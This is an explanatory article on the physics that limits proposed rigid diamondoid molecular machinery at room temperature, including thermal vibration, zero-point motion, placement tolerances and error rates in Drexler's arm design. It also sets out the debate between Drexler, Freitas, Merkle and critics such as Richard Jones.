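# Thermal noise, adhesion and friction as limits on rigid molecular machinery at room temperature

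## What is proposed and which physics decides it

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology that would build objects by carrying reactive molecules to chosen places and bonding them there. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, outlined it in 1981 and developed it at length in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The machines would be about a hundred nanometres long (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre) and made of diamondoid, a stiff, densely bonded solid resembling diamond. Nobody has built such a machine. Physicists, chemists and engineers have long disagreed about whether they could work at room temperature, where heat shakes every part, surfaces tend to stick and moving parts lose energy.

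### What the arm would do

Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing its ingredients and letting heat make them collide at random until enough of them meet in the right way. Drexler's alternative is positional assembly, in which a machine moves each part into place. When the machine positions reacting molecules to make or break chemical bonds, the process is called mechanosynthesis.

Diamond is the standard example. Its surface normally carries a layer of hydrogen atoms that makes it inert, so a builder has to remove some of them before adding anything. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) describes the sequence. A robotic arm lowers a tool that ends in a carbon atom with one unused bond. This tip binds hydrogen strongly enough to pull a chosen atom off the surface. After removing two neighbouring hydrogens, the arm brings up a different tool, which holds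 a pair of carbon atoms through links to oxygen. The pair bonds to the bare spot, the links to the tool break, and the arm withdraws. The cycle then repeats a fraction of a nanometre away. The process needs a vacuum or an inert gas, because tips this reactive would bond to stray molecules.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle have developed the proposal further than anyone except Drexler. Their *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) counts 49 parts and about four million atoms in the arm that Drexler designed, excluding its base, power supply and controls. The arm is 100 nm long and 30 nm across. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the width as 35 nm and describes rotating shafts that extend and tilt the arm, and a channel 7 nm wide that fresh tools travel up. The arm also supplies the push when a reaction needs one. A force of one nanonewton, which is large for a single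 molecule, would bend the arm by only 0.04 nm.

### From one sentence to a book

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from the fact that cells already contain motors, struts and bearings made of protein. He proposed that engineers learn to design proteins, build simple machines from them, and use those machines to make a second generation out of rigid, densely bonded solids that would need neither water nor mild temperatures. He argued by analogy and left detailed design for later. He gave heat little more than a sentence, arguing that thermal vibrations are a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a molecular tool can be positioned with atomic precision. He accepted that heat would cause some errors and expected machines to detect and correct them.

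Much depends on that sentence. An atom inside a solid does stay close to its neighbours, but the tip of a long arm can move further out of position, because the flex of every part between it and the base adds up.

Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the "assembler", a programmable device resembling a tiny industrial robot. His 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, came next, followed by *Nanosystems* (1992), which expanded the single sentence on heat into chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and damage, and energy loss. Its ambitions were also greater. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, lists the book's headline figures: placement of reactive molecules to about 0.1 nm, more than a million operations per second from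 each device, and a kilogram of product in under three hours.

### Heat, stiffness and bonds

Heat is random motion, and its natural unit at the molecular scale is the thermal energy kT, which is Boltzmann's constant multiplied by absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Each independent way a part can move or flex holds about this much energy, and the amount fluctuates from moment to moment.

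| Quantity | Value | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon–carbon bond in diamond, length | 0.15 nm | 1 bond length |
| Atom, width of its electron cloud | 0.3 nm | 2 bond lengths |
| Typical protein, width | 5 nm | 30 bond lengths |
| Proposed arm, length | 100 nm | 650 bond lengths |
| Thermal energy at 300 K | 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1 kT |
| Hydrogen bond in water | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 8 kT |
| Work done by 1 nanonewton over 0.1 nm | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 24 kT |
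| Carbon–carbon bond, energy to break it | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 140 kT |

*The atom's width comes from Freitas and the arm's length from Freitas and Merkle. The other sizes and bond energies are rounded textbook values. The work done by the force and the right-hand column are own calculations.*

The energies matter because the chance that heat concentrates an energy E in one place falls exponentially with E, as e^(−E/kT). If a bond has about 10¹³ chances to break each second, roughly the rate at which atoms vibrate, a hydrogen bond at 8 kT breaks billions of times a second. A carbon–carbon bond at 140 kT lasts far longer than the age of the universe, so room-temperature heat does not tear diamond apart (own calculation, ignoring strain and chemical attack). Biological machines are nearer the bottom of the energy scale. Physicists call matter soft when the energies that hold it together are comparable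 to thermal energy, as Jones explains in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*. Much of what keeps a protein in shape is that weak.

A part can be very hard to break and still easy to displace. How easily it moves depends on its stiffness, the force needed to displace it by a given distance, measured in newtons per metre (N/m). Freitas gives 440 N/m for a single carbon–carbon bond and about 25 N/m for Drexler's whole arm. The arm, which has four million atoms, is about eighteen times less stiff than one of the bonds inside it because small displacements add up along its length. Thermal motion displaces a part further when the part is less stiff or hotter.

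Much of the public argument conflates two kinds of thermal motion. Brownian motion is the random movement of a small object, most familiar in a fluid, where molecules strike the object from all sides. An object free to drift in water wanders further from its starting point over time. Thermal vibration is the random shaking of a part held in place. The part keeps returning to its intended position, and the typical size of its excursions does not grow with time. A vacuum eliminates the collisions but not the vibration, because the part and its mounting already contain heat. Adding gas would not increase the vibration. Freitas quotes Drexler's explanation that a gas molecule hitting a vibrating part at the same temperature is as likely to remove energy as to add it.

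Some well-known objections therefore don't apply to the arm. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), the physicist Richard Jones explained that a miniature submarine in the bloodstream would fail because viscosity would dominate its motion, Brownian motion would jostle it and flex its mechanisms, and strong surface forces would make it stick to the first thing it touched. An arm sealed in a vacuum avoids the problem of viscosity, but flexing and sticking remain threats.

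### The two positions

Drexler, Merkle and Freitas agree that heat is a serious constraint but hold that stiffness can deal with it. Freitas and Merkle treat thermal noise as a design requirement for every structure linking the tool to the workpiece. They report that, by Drexler's calculations, the arm could work at room temperature in a vacuum with perhaps one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

The error rate has to be low because the products contain many atoms. According to MIT Technology Review, a chemist is pleased with a reaction that fails once in a hundred times, and the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, errs about once in 10,000. If each operation placed one atom, a ribosome's error rate would leave about 400 misplaced atoms in a copy of the four-million-atom arm. At one error in 10⁸, which Drexler thought a minimal assembler could tolerate, about one copy in 25 would contain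 a fault (own calculations).

Freitas and Merkle answer critics who call gears and bearings naive at this scale by pointing out that cells contain recognisable motors, struts and bearings. They blame the sticking seen in today's micromachines on surfaces that are rough at the molecular level, a fault that atomically precise parts would not share. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), more than twenty years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler kept to the central claim and still rested the case on computer models of stiff structures.

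Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, assessed *Nanosystems* in a post on his blog Soft Machines, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He called the book carefully written and found no obvious error that would quickly invalidate it, and no physical law that the proposals obviously break. He objected that nanoscale science had since overtaken some of its estimates, and that many vital components were still "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design. He thought proponents seriously underestimated the effects of surface forces and Brownian motion, above all in devices meant for ambient conditions rather than for great cold and ultra-high vacuum. Drexler's arm would operate in such a vacuum, but not at low temperature. Jones expects more from soft machines, flexible devices that use thermal motion as proteins do.

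The two camps are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group pursuing diamondoid manufacturing, keeps a long list of unsolved technical problems that includes criticisms from Jones and the physicist Philip Moriarty. The two camps now also have some laboratory work to debate. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes recent experiments, with Freitas and Merkle as coauthors, in which researchers removed selected atoms from a surface and deposited carbon fragments at chosen sites.

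### Law, design and time

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering three different questions: whether physics forbids such machines, whether a particular design would work, and how long it would take to build one.

Jones and the proponents nearly agree on physical law, though there is no wider consensus. Reviewers for the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speeds or efficiencies such systems would eventually reach.

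Showing that a design would work is harder, because all its parts have to work together. In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones accepted that *Nanosystems* lays out the right method for calculating thermal noise, but he found that the book applies it only to the tip of the arm. The tip stays within an atomic diameter of its target, which he considered necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The electric motor meant to drive such machines exists only in outline.

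In 1999, Freitas went from the conclusion that molecular nanotechnology "violates no physical laws" to the claim that the proper question was "when" and no longer "if". That claim doesn't follow, because a machine can obey every physical law and still jam. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating the lack of a working machine as proof that none is possible.

Estimates of how long development would take have varied most. Jones quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, as saying that a fabricator could plausibly be built within a decade. He thought that highly implausible even if all the science were already known, and about two decades later no fabricator exists. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the center's research director, later told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough given heavy investment and agreement on which approach to take. The other three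 experts it interviewed, including Jones and Moriarty, expected development to take longer.

Rigid molecular machinery comes up in arguments about AI because some scenarios have a very capable system using it to gain physical power. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, notes that some futurists warn of advanced AI using it to wipe out humanity, though he does not expect this himself. Such a system might design parts far faster than people can, but it would face the same thermal energy (kT), bond stiffness and surface adhesion, so the time it could save depends on how much of the difficulty is design work.

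### The order of the checks

A reader can check a concrete proposal against the physics in the following order. Failing some checks would rule out much more than failing others.

1. How far does heat move a single part? If even a short, solid piece of diamond strayed by a large fraction of a bond length, no diamondoid design could place atoms reliably at room temperature. Cooling would be the only way out.
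2. How accurately must a tool arrive to make the right bond and no other? A failure here rules out a particular reaction. The designer can look for a more forgiving one, or accept more errors and inspect the work.
3. How stiff is the whole machine, from the tool through the arm and base to the workpiece? An arm that fails may pass if it is shorter or thicker, at a cost in reach or bulk.
4. Do surfaces stay intact, clean and separable? Surface atoms may rearrange themselves into a different pattern, stray molecules may bond to them, and adhesion may hold touching parts together. Failure here is more serious than a wobbly arm, because it can affect every part in the machine and extra stiffness may not cure it.
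5. How much energy do moving parts lose to friction? Moderate losses would force the machine to run slowly, so the extraordinary production figures would go before the machine did. Severe losses would heat the parts and make surface damage more likely.
6. Do machines of this size have to work as cells do? If so, the diamondoid route closes and molecular machinery survives in softer forms, with a different range of products and working conditions.
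7. What have experiments shown, and at what temperature? If reactions that look sound on a computer fail in a warm laboratory, the calculations behind the earlier answers lose much of their authority. A success with a full-sized microscope would establish that the reaction works, and would leave open whether an arm 100 nm long could carry it out.

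## How far heat moves a part

Estimating how far heat moves a single part takes only a stiffness, a temperature and one line of algebra. Drexler's chapter on positional uncertainty in *Nanosystems* does this for held parts, stretching rods and bending rods, using both classical and quantum mechanics.

### From heat to distance

A held part behaves like a weight on a spring. When it is displaced a distance x from its resting place, the structure holding it pushes back with a force k_s·x, where k_s is the stiffness, and stores energy ½k_s·x². Real parts can flex in many ways at once, but for small vibrations each way acts as a simple, essentially independent oscillator (*Putting mechanics into quantum mechanics*, Physics Today).

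The equipartition theorem, a standard result of classical statistical physics, supplies the energy. At temperature T, every term in the energy that depends on the square of a position or a speed holds ½kT on average. The held part has two such terms, the energy of motion ½mv² and the stored energy ½k_s·x². For the stored energy this means

½k_s⟨x²⟩ = ½kT

where the angle brackets mark an average over time. Cancelling the halves, dividing by k_s and taking the square root gives the thermal displacement:

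σ = √(kT/k_s)

How far heat moves a part does not depend on the part's mass, because mass affects only its kinetic energy. A heavier part vibrates more slowly but, on average, just as far. Damping does not change the distance either, because the surrounding gas or liquid returns as much energy to the vibration as it removes. Making a part bulkier reduces how far it moves only if the added material also makes it stiffer.

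Drexler's arm has a stiffness of 25 N/m, so kT/k_s is 1.7 × 10⁻²² square metres. The square root of this is the typical displacement in one direction, 0.013 nm, or about 9% of a carbon–carbon bond length. If the arm were equally stiff in all three directions, the typical distance between tip and target would be √3 times larger, or 0.022 nm (own calculations).

A familiar comparison is the atomic force microscope (AFM), which maps a surface with a fine tip on a flexible beam called a cantilever. *Functionalized AFM probes for force spectroscopy* (2013) models a cantilever with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m at 300 K and finds that its slowest bending motion accounts for 97% of the thermal fluctuation at the free end. Treating the cantilever as a single spring therefore introduces very little error.

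| Stiffness (N/m) | σ at 300 K (nm) | Share of a carbon–carbon bond length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 136% | Soft AFM cantilever; two atoms touching without a bond |
| 1 | 0.064 | 43% | – |
| 10 | 0.020 | 14% | Typical nanometre-scale diamondoid part (proposed) |
| 25 | 0.013 | 9% | Drexler's arm (proposed) |
| 440 | 0.003 | 2% | Single carbon–carbon bond |

*The displacements and percentages are own calculations from the classical formula. Apart from the cantilever, the examples and their stiffnesses come from Freitas.*

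Freitas also gives a stiffness of 1,000 N/m for a solid diamondoid cube 1 nm on a side, a hundred times the value he calls typical for small components. Shape probably explains much of the difference, because slender parts bend far more easily than they compress. A diamond cube of that size does have a stiffness of about 1,000 N/m in compression (own calculation). Heat would change its length by about 0.002 nm, or 1% of a bond length.

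Short, solid pieces of diamond therefore pass the first check comfortably. But at the soft end of the table, a single contact between unbonded atoms lets them move by more than a bond length. The spring model becomes doubtful at that distance because the attraction between the atoms weakens as they separate.

### How well the formula holds

Microscopists routinely use the formula to calculate a cantilever's stiffness from how much it trembles. Most commercial atomic force microscopes include this procedure, according to *"Noiseless" thermal noise measurement of atomic force microscopy cantilevers* (2017). The tremble at the free end ranges from about 0.005 to 0.5 nm, according to *Large colloidal probes for atomic force microscopy* (2020). This calibration can't test the formula because it assumes the formula is right.

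Welker, de Faria Elsner and Giessibl (2011), in *Application of the equipartition theorem to the thermal excitation*, tested the formula on a quartz tuning fork of the kind used in watches, with a stiffness of 1,800 N/m. They chilled the fork in liquid nitrogen and recorded its undriven vibration as it warmed from 140 to 300 K. The square of the amplitude rose in proportion to temperature, as predicted. The amplitude itself was also close to the prediction, with no adjustable numbers, and a 9% error in the assumed sensitivity of the fork's electrical signal would explain the remaining gap. The predicted movement of each prong at 300 K is only about 0.001 nm (own calculation). The close match shows that the formula also works for objects stiffer than a single bond.

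The Yale doctoral thesis *Persistent Currents in Normal Metal Rings* (2011) reports a similar result for a soft cantilever of about 0.02 N/m. Its squared displacement, plotted against the refrigerator's temperature, gave a straight line. If such a line flattened at low temperature, heat would be leaking into the cantilever from outside, and if it did not pass through zero, something besides heat would be shaking the cantilever.

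A long, thin piece of carbon can be very floppy. *Interrelation of elasticity and thermal bath in nanotube cantilevers* (Tepsic, Gruber and colleagues, 2021) studied carbon nanotubes a few atomic layers thick and about a micrometre long, each fixed at one end. The study derived an elastic modulus of about a million megapascals from the size of the tubes' thermal motion and from electron microscope images, similar to earlier predictions and measurements. With that modulus, a single-layer tube 2 nm across and a micrometre long would have a stiffness of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ N/m, and heat would move its free end by about 35 nm, more than 200 bond lengths (own calculation).

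### Vacuum and drift

Heat still makes parts vibrate in a vacuum. *Intrinsic thermal vibrations of suspended doubly clamped single-wall carbon nanotubes* reports that nanotubes fixed at both ends look blurred in electron microscope images, which are taken in a vacuum. A tube one micrometre long is expected to move by around 10 nm, which the microscope can easily resolve.

A held part stays near its resting place, though people sometimes picture it wandering like a speck in water. A free sphere 100 nm across in room-temperature water drifts about 3 micrometres along any given direction in one second, and ten times as far in a hundred seconds. Over either period, an arm with a stiffness of 25 N/m stays within a few hundredths of a nanometre of its resting place nearly all the time (own calculations).

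Zyvex Labs' *APM Q and A* uses this distinction to answer the "Brownian motion" objection to building with atomic precision, and its answer is right about held parts. It also cites the thousands of researchers who image and move single atoms, but their microscopes are vastly larger than a tiny arm, so their work is weaker evidence of what such an arm could do.

The formula covers only directions in which something pushes the part back. A rod that slides freely along a channel has almost no stiffness in that direction, so it wanders until it meets a stop.

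### When quantum motion matters

According to the classical formula, all motion ceases at absolute zero. In reality every held part keeps a residual zero-point motion, a quantum effect that no amount of cooling removes. Yang and Kawazoe (2011), in *Characterization of Zero-point Vibration in One-Component Crystals*, give the full expression for atoms in a crystal. For a single oscillator it becomes

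σ² = (ħ/mω)(n + ½)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and ω = √(k_s/m) is the angular frequency of the vibration. The average number of energy quanta supplied by heat is n = 1/(e^(ħω/kT) − 1), and the ½ is the zero-point contribution. When n is large, the ½ is negligible and the expression reduces to the classical kT/k_s. Unlike the classical result, the full expression depends on mass, because mass helps set the frequency.

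A carbon atom held by one bond of stiffness 440 N/m vibrates so fast that n, its mean number of vibrational quanta, is only about 0.02 at room temperature. Nearly all its motion is zero-point motion. Its root-mean-square displacement is 0.0043 nm, 40% more than the classical 0.0031 nm (own calculation). Freitas gives a zero-point amplitude of 0.015 nm for the same atom, which is about 2.5 times too large because his estimate uses angular frequency where the formula needs cycles per second. The correct peak amplitude is 0.006 nm, or 0.0042 nm root-mean-square.

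The whole arm, by contrast, has four million atoms, and about a quarter of its mass moves with the tip. It would vibrate roughly 5.6 billion times a second, so n would be about 1,100. Zero-point motion alone would move the tip by 0.0003 nm, compared with 0.013 nm from heat (own calculation).

Calculations for real crystals also show that heat's share of the motion depends on what is moving. Yang and Kawazoe attribute about 86.5% of the mean-square displacement of an atom in diamond at 298 K to zero-point vibration, compared with 20.6% in aluminium, whose atoms are heavier and more loosely held. In graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, heat contributes twice as much as zero-point motion, according to *Dark-field transmission electron microscopy and the Debye-Waller factor of graphene* (2012). Heat easily excites the long, slow waves that a large sheet can carry, but the atoms in a sheet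 10 micrometres across still move within its plane by slightly less than 5% of a bond length.

Ward's World's *Nanotechnology*, an encyclopedia article, is therefore correct that thermal vibration far outweighs quantum uncertainty for nanomechanical parts at room temperature, though this would be wrong for the individual atoms inside them. At the end of the arm, the two effects add as squares, so including the last atom's own 0.0043 nm with the arm's 0.013 nm raises the total by only about 5% (own calculation).

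### Does measurement disturb the arm?

In online debates about *Nanosystems*, a further quantum objection has come up. To confine a part within a distance Δx, the argument goes, a mechanism has to respond quickly to the part's position, and whatever responds to position also disturbs it. The disturbance is a random force ΔF that obeys

Δx·ΔF ≥ (ħ/2) × bandwidth

where the bandwidth measures how fast the mechanism responds. Accurate, fast control would then create its own noise.

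A detector disturbs the object it measures, so quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can continuously track the object's position. Physics Today's *Nanoelectromechanical system approaches the quantum detection limit* (2006) describes this limit, but adds that thermal noise is often what restricts sensitivity, and that the detector's disturbance can cool the object.

Measuring the arm's position would disturb it only slightly. Tracking its tip to 0.01 nm with a bandwidth of 10 billion per second would produce a random force of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons, some 20,000 times weaker than the one-nanonewton push the arm may have to deliver. Even a weak random force can build up a vibration if it acts at the arm's natural frequency, so it is fairer to compare this force with the random forces from heat. Those would be about a hundred times stronger, even in an arm so lightly damped that its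 vibration lasted for hundreds of swings (own calculations).

The objection also assumes continuous measurement, which an arm held by its own stiffness does not need. The expression for σ already includes the quantum uncertainty of such an arm. In the same exchange, the critic accepted that the book's figures keep the moving part in place, and objected instead that its figures for energy loss are implausibly close to quantum limits. This may be a good objection, but it concerns friction and gives no reason to expect a larger σ.

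### Rare excursions

The part's typical displacement is σ, but it often moves further. The chance of storing an energy E falls as e^(−E/kT), and the energy here is ½k_s·x², so the chance of finding the part near x falls as e^(−x²/2σ²). This is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. At a random moment, the part has a 32% chance of being more than one σ from its resting place. The chance is 0.3% for more than three σ and 1 in 1.7 million for more than five σ.

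An arm vibrating 5.6 billion times a second would pass five σ, or 0.064 nm, about 40,000 times a second (own calculation), even though the chance of finding it that far out at any given moment is only one in 1.7 million. A machine with a typical error of 0.013 nm would therefore fail almost at once if it could not tolerate even a brief error of 0.064 nm.

The tails of the curve are also extremely sensitive to σ. At any given moment, the arm has a chance of about 8 in 10¹⁵ of being more than 0.1 nm off in a chosen direction. If its stiffness fell to a quarter, σ would double and the chance would rise to about 1 in 10,000, more than ten billion times higher (own calculations). A modest error in estimating stiffness can therefore mean that a design expected to be reliable is useless. The same sensitivity can help designers, and Ward's World argues that careful design could make misalignments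 as large as an atomic diameter extremely rare.

The bell curve is accurate only where force rises in proportion to distance, as in an ideal spring. This holds for an arm 100 nm long bent by 0.1 nm, but not for a chemical bond stretched by the same distance, because bonds weaken as they stretch and eventually break. The bell curve therefore underestimates the chance of an extreme stretch. Ward's World notes that infrequent, high-amplitude vibrations can break even strong bonds, and that one broken bond would typically disable a molecular machine.

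### What averaging can remove

A microscope can locate an atom to within much less than the distance the atom or the tip vibrates, because the image averages over many vibrations. If the readings are independent, the error in their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. *Constraints on Yukawa-Type Deviations from Newtonian Gravity at 20 Microns* describes the same effect in a force measurement, where the uncertainty from a cantilever's thermal noise fell with the square root of the averaging time.

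Averaging gives a more precise estimate of a part's resting position but does not reduce its motion. A slow instrument records less vibration because it smooths out the rapid swings. Once the instrument is fast enough to follow them, the total vibration it records is √(kT/k_s) regardless of bandwidth, as *Thermal frequency noise in low oscillation amplitude Dynamic Scanning Force Microscopy* (2010) explains.

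A chemical reaction depends on where the arm is when the bond forms, rather than on its average position. A bond vibrates in roughly 10⁻¹³ seconds or less, while the arm takes nearly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to complete a swing (own calculation), so the arm is practically stationary while the reacting atoms bond. An engineer could use averaged measurements to correct an arm that was consistently 0.05 nm to the left, but not to correct the random part of the error.

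Detector noise is as often positive as negative, so it cancels from an average position, but its square is always positive and adds to the measured ⟨x²⟩ however long the recording runs. *"Noiseless" thermal noise measurement of atomic force microscopy cantilevers* gives this as the reason stiff cantilevers are hard to calibrate, since their thermal motion is small compared with the remaining noise.

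### Cooling or stiffening

A designer can reduce σ by cooling the machine or making it stiffer. Because σ depends on the square roots of temperature and stiffness, large changes in either bring only modest reductions. Cooling from 300 K to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, only halves σ, as does making the part four times stiffer. Cooling to 4 K with liquid helium divides σ by about 8.7. To match that at room temperature, the part would have to be 75 times stiffer.

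| Stiffness (N/m) | σ at 300 K (nm) | σ at 77 K (nm) | σ at 4 K (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.0074 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.0065 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.0064 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 |

*Own calculations from the classical formula, with stiffness held constant.*

Zyvex Labs suggests that builders can cool a less stiff device until its vibration no longer matters. Whether this works depends on how soft the device is. A device with a stiffness of 1 N/m would be steadier at 4 K than Drexler's arm at room temperature, but one with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m would still move by two-thirds of a bond length when cooled with liquid nitrogen.

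Cooling stiffens carbon nanotubes only slightly. Tepsic and colleagues found that the elastic modulus of their nanotubes fell by about 173 parts per million for each degree of warming. At that rate, cooling a tube from room temperature to 77 K would make it about 4% stiffer and reduce σ by a further 2% (own calculation).

Zero-point motion also limits how much cooling can reduce displacement. At 4 K the arm as a whole would move by only 0.0015 nm, but the last atom on its tip would still move by almost 0.0042 nm. The combined displacement would be about 0.0045 nm, a third of the room-temperature value, even though the arm's own motion would have fallen almost ninefold (own calculation). Extra stiffness also reduces zero-point motion less than it reduces thermal motion. Zero-point displacement falls with the fourth root of stiffness, so a bond four times stiffer would reduce it by only 30%.

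In practice, as a part is cooled, vibration from outside can exceed its thermal motion before the quantum limit matters. Welker and colleagues studied a microscope sensor at 4.4 K, a tuning fork with one prong glued to a heavy base. Heat alone should have moved it by 184 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre), but they measured 499, the motion expected at 32.5 K. Mechanical noise in the apparatus caused the excess, and they calculated that heat would dominate only if the base moved by less than about two billionths of a nanometre. Floor vibrations would hardly move an arm 100 nm long, because its natural frequency is billions of cycles per second. Its own motors and neighbouring arms might shake it, and σ does not include motion from either source.

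## How accurately a tool must be placed to make the right bond

Heat typically moves the tip of Drexler's proposed arm about 0.013 nm in any one direction. Whether that is small enough depends on the reaction's tolerance, which is the largest misplacement at which the intended bond still forms and no other does. Tolerance can differ several-fold between two sites on the same piece of diamond.

### What sets the tolerance

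The distance from the target to the nearest wrong site gives a first estimate of how accurately a tool must be placed. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nm apart, so a tool aimed at one atom may have another possible target about that far away. Larger building blocks allow larger placement errors.

The atoms around a site can make the tolerance for placement error smaller in one direction than in another. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues (2006) simulated tools placing pairs of carbon atoms on the bare (110) face of diamond, which has parallel troughs. A lone pair could be up to 0.05 nm off across the trough, or 0.1 nm off along it, and still bond correctly. When the pair had to fit into a gap between two others, the limits became 0.1 nm across the trough and 0.03 nm along it. The limit along the trough is probably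 tighter because the neighbouring pairs sit at either end of the gap.

Angular tolerances were looser. A tool placing a lone pair could twist by 30° either way and rock by 15° in its less tolerant direction. When filling the gap, it could twist by only 10° one way and 22.5° the other. Tilting a tool 1 nm long by 15° about its base moves the tip 0.26 nm (own calculation), which would already put the tip too far from its target.

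A tool can be placed less accurately if the wrong site is slow to react. Most reactions have an energy barrier, the energy that atoms must gain before they can rearrange. Chemists often give it in electronvolts (eV), and 1 eV is about 39 kT at room temperature. A tool that strays over a site with a high barrier will probably move away without reacting.

Bare diamond offers little protection of this kind. In *Growth of (110) diamond using pure dicarbon*, Sternberg, Kaukonen, Nieminen and colleagues (2001) calculated that free carbon pairs landing on the (110) face met barriers of only 0 to 0.6 eV and released 8 to 10 eV when they bonded. Pairs landing on top of earlier ones bonded about 3 eV less strongly. A misplaced pair would therefore still be held by at least 5 eV, or about 190 kT, and could become a permanent defect. Freitas's patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis,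 and its method of manufacture* includes calculations of misplaced pairs to establish how precise the placement must be.

### The chance of a miss

A tool above a surface can stray in two directions at once. If it is equally stiff in both, the chance of finding it at a particular spot a distance r from its target is proportional to e^(−k_s·r²/2kT). Adding up all the spots further away than d gives

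P(r > d) = e^(−k_s·d²/2kT)

The exponent is the stored energy, ½k_s·d², divided by kT, so doubling the stiffness k_s squares the probability, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million. Doubling the distance d raises the probability to the fourth power.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Beyond 0.077 nm | Beyond 0.1 nm | Beyond 0.154 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 30% | 6% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,300 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
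| 25 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁻³² |

*Own calculations at 300 K. The distances are half a carbon–carbon bond length, a round figure and a full bond length.*

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how far the tool is assumed to stray before it bonds to the wrong atom. If a tool reacts only when it is almost directly over an atom, it must stray the full 0.154 nm to react with the neighbour. If it reacts with whichever atom is closer, it makes an error once it passes the midpoint, at 0.077 nm. For a stiffness of 10 N/m, an error is about two billion times more likely under the second assumption.

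Drexler's *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015) describes a much softer machine. Its tool would activate chosen sites about 1 nm apart, and building blocks drifting in the surrounding liquid would bond only to those sites. Drexler counted a placement as an error only if the tool strayed the full distance between sites. He calculated that a stiffness of 0.25 N/m, a hundredth of his diamondoid arm's, would keep such errors below 10⁻¹⁴. Folded proteins might then be stiff enough to build with. But the tool would be past the midpoint between sites about once in 1,900 (own calculation), so the design depends on the tool's chemical reach being much shorter than the spacing between sites.

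Energy barriers can provide some of the reliability that positioning alone does not, because the chance of error falls exponentially with the total energy an error requires. Suppose the wrong site is 0.1 nm away and its barrier is 0.5 eV higher than the right one's. A tool with a stiffness of 10 N/m needs 12 kT to reach the wrong site and 19 kT more to react there than at the right one. The higher barrier reduces the chance of error from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, about what a much stiffer tool would achieve without it (own calculation).

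The formula describes a single moment, but at a million operations per second, the arm would swing about 5,600 times during each operation (own calculation). A tool within bonding range for the whole operation could move off target thousands of times, unless the correct bond formed early and held it in place.

### One error in 10¹⁵

Turning the formula round gives the stiffness needed for a chosen error rate P:

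k_s = 2kT·ln(1/P)/d²

Limiting errors to one in 10¹⁵ with a tolerance of 0.1 nm requires a stiffness of about 29 N/m, slightly more than the arm's 25 N/m. One error in 10⁸ would require about 15 N/m. Making errors ten million times rarer therefore requires less than twice the stiffness, whereas halving the tolerance requires four times the stiffness (own calculations).

In 2013, Drexler gave typical figures of at least 20 N/m for stiffness, about 0.15 nm for tolerance, and more than 50 kT for the energy barrier against straying that far. He estimated the resulting error rate at about 10⁻¹⁵ per operation. The formula gives 3 × 10⁻²⁴ for the same stiffness and tolerance, so his estimate leaves a large margin. The tolerance could shrink to 0.12 nm, or the stiffness could fall to 13 N/m, before the error rate reached 10⁻¹⁵. At a tolerance of 0.1 nm, the rate would be 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is above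 his estimate (own calculations).

The estimate also applies to a particular task, which Freitas and Merkle describe as making a molecular fragment react with the chosen end of a carbon–carbon double bond. The two ends are only 0.134 nm apart. If the fragment simply reacted with the nearer end, an arm with a stiffness of 25 N/m would make the wrong bond about once in a million attempts (own calculation, counting a stray in any direction as an error). An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ requires the reaction itself to favour the correct end. This may be a fair assumption, and *Nanosystems* models placement with an energy landscape that changes over time, which is more realistic than a fixed cut-off. But the 10⁻¹⁵ figure may not hold for other reactions.

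The tolerances from Peng and colleagues are much harder to meet. At any moment, Drexler's arm would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the 0.05 nm limit for a lone pair, and about a 1 in 50 chance of exceeding the 0.03 nm limit in the gap. Lowering that second chance even to 1 in 10⁸, which Freitas and Merkle give as an acceptable error rate for Drexler's minimal assembler, would need a stiffness of about 150 N/m along the trough (own calculations). These estimates could be too high, because attraction from the surface may guide the pair into place. A builder could also lay pairs in an order that leaves fewer gaps. Still, 0.15 nm looks generous as a typical tolerance for building diamond from carbon pairs.

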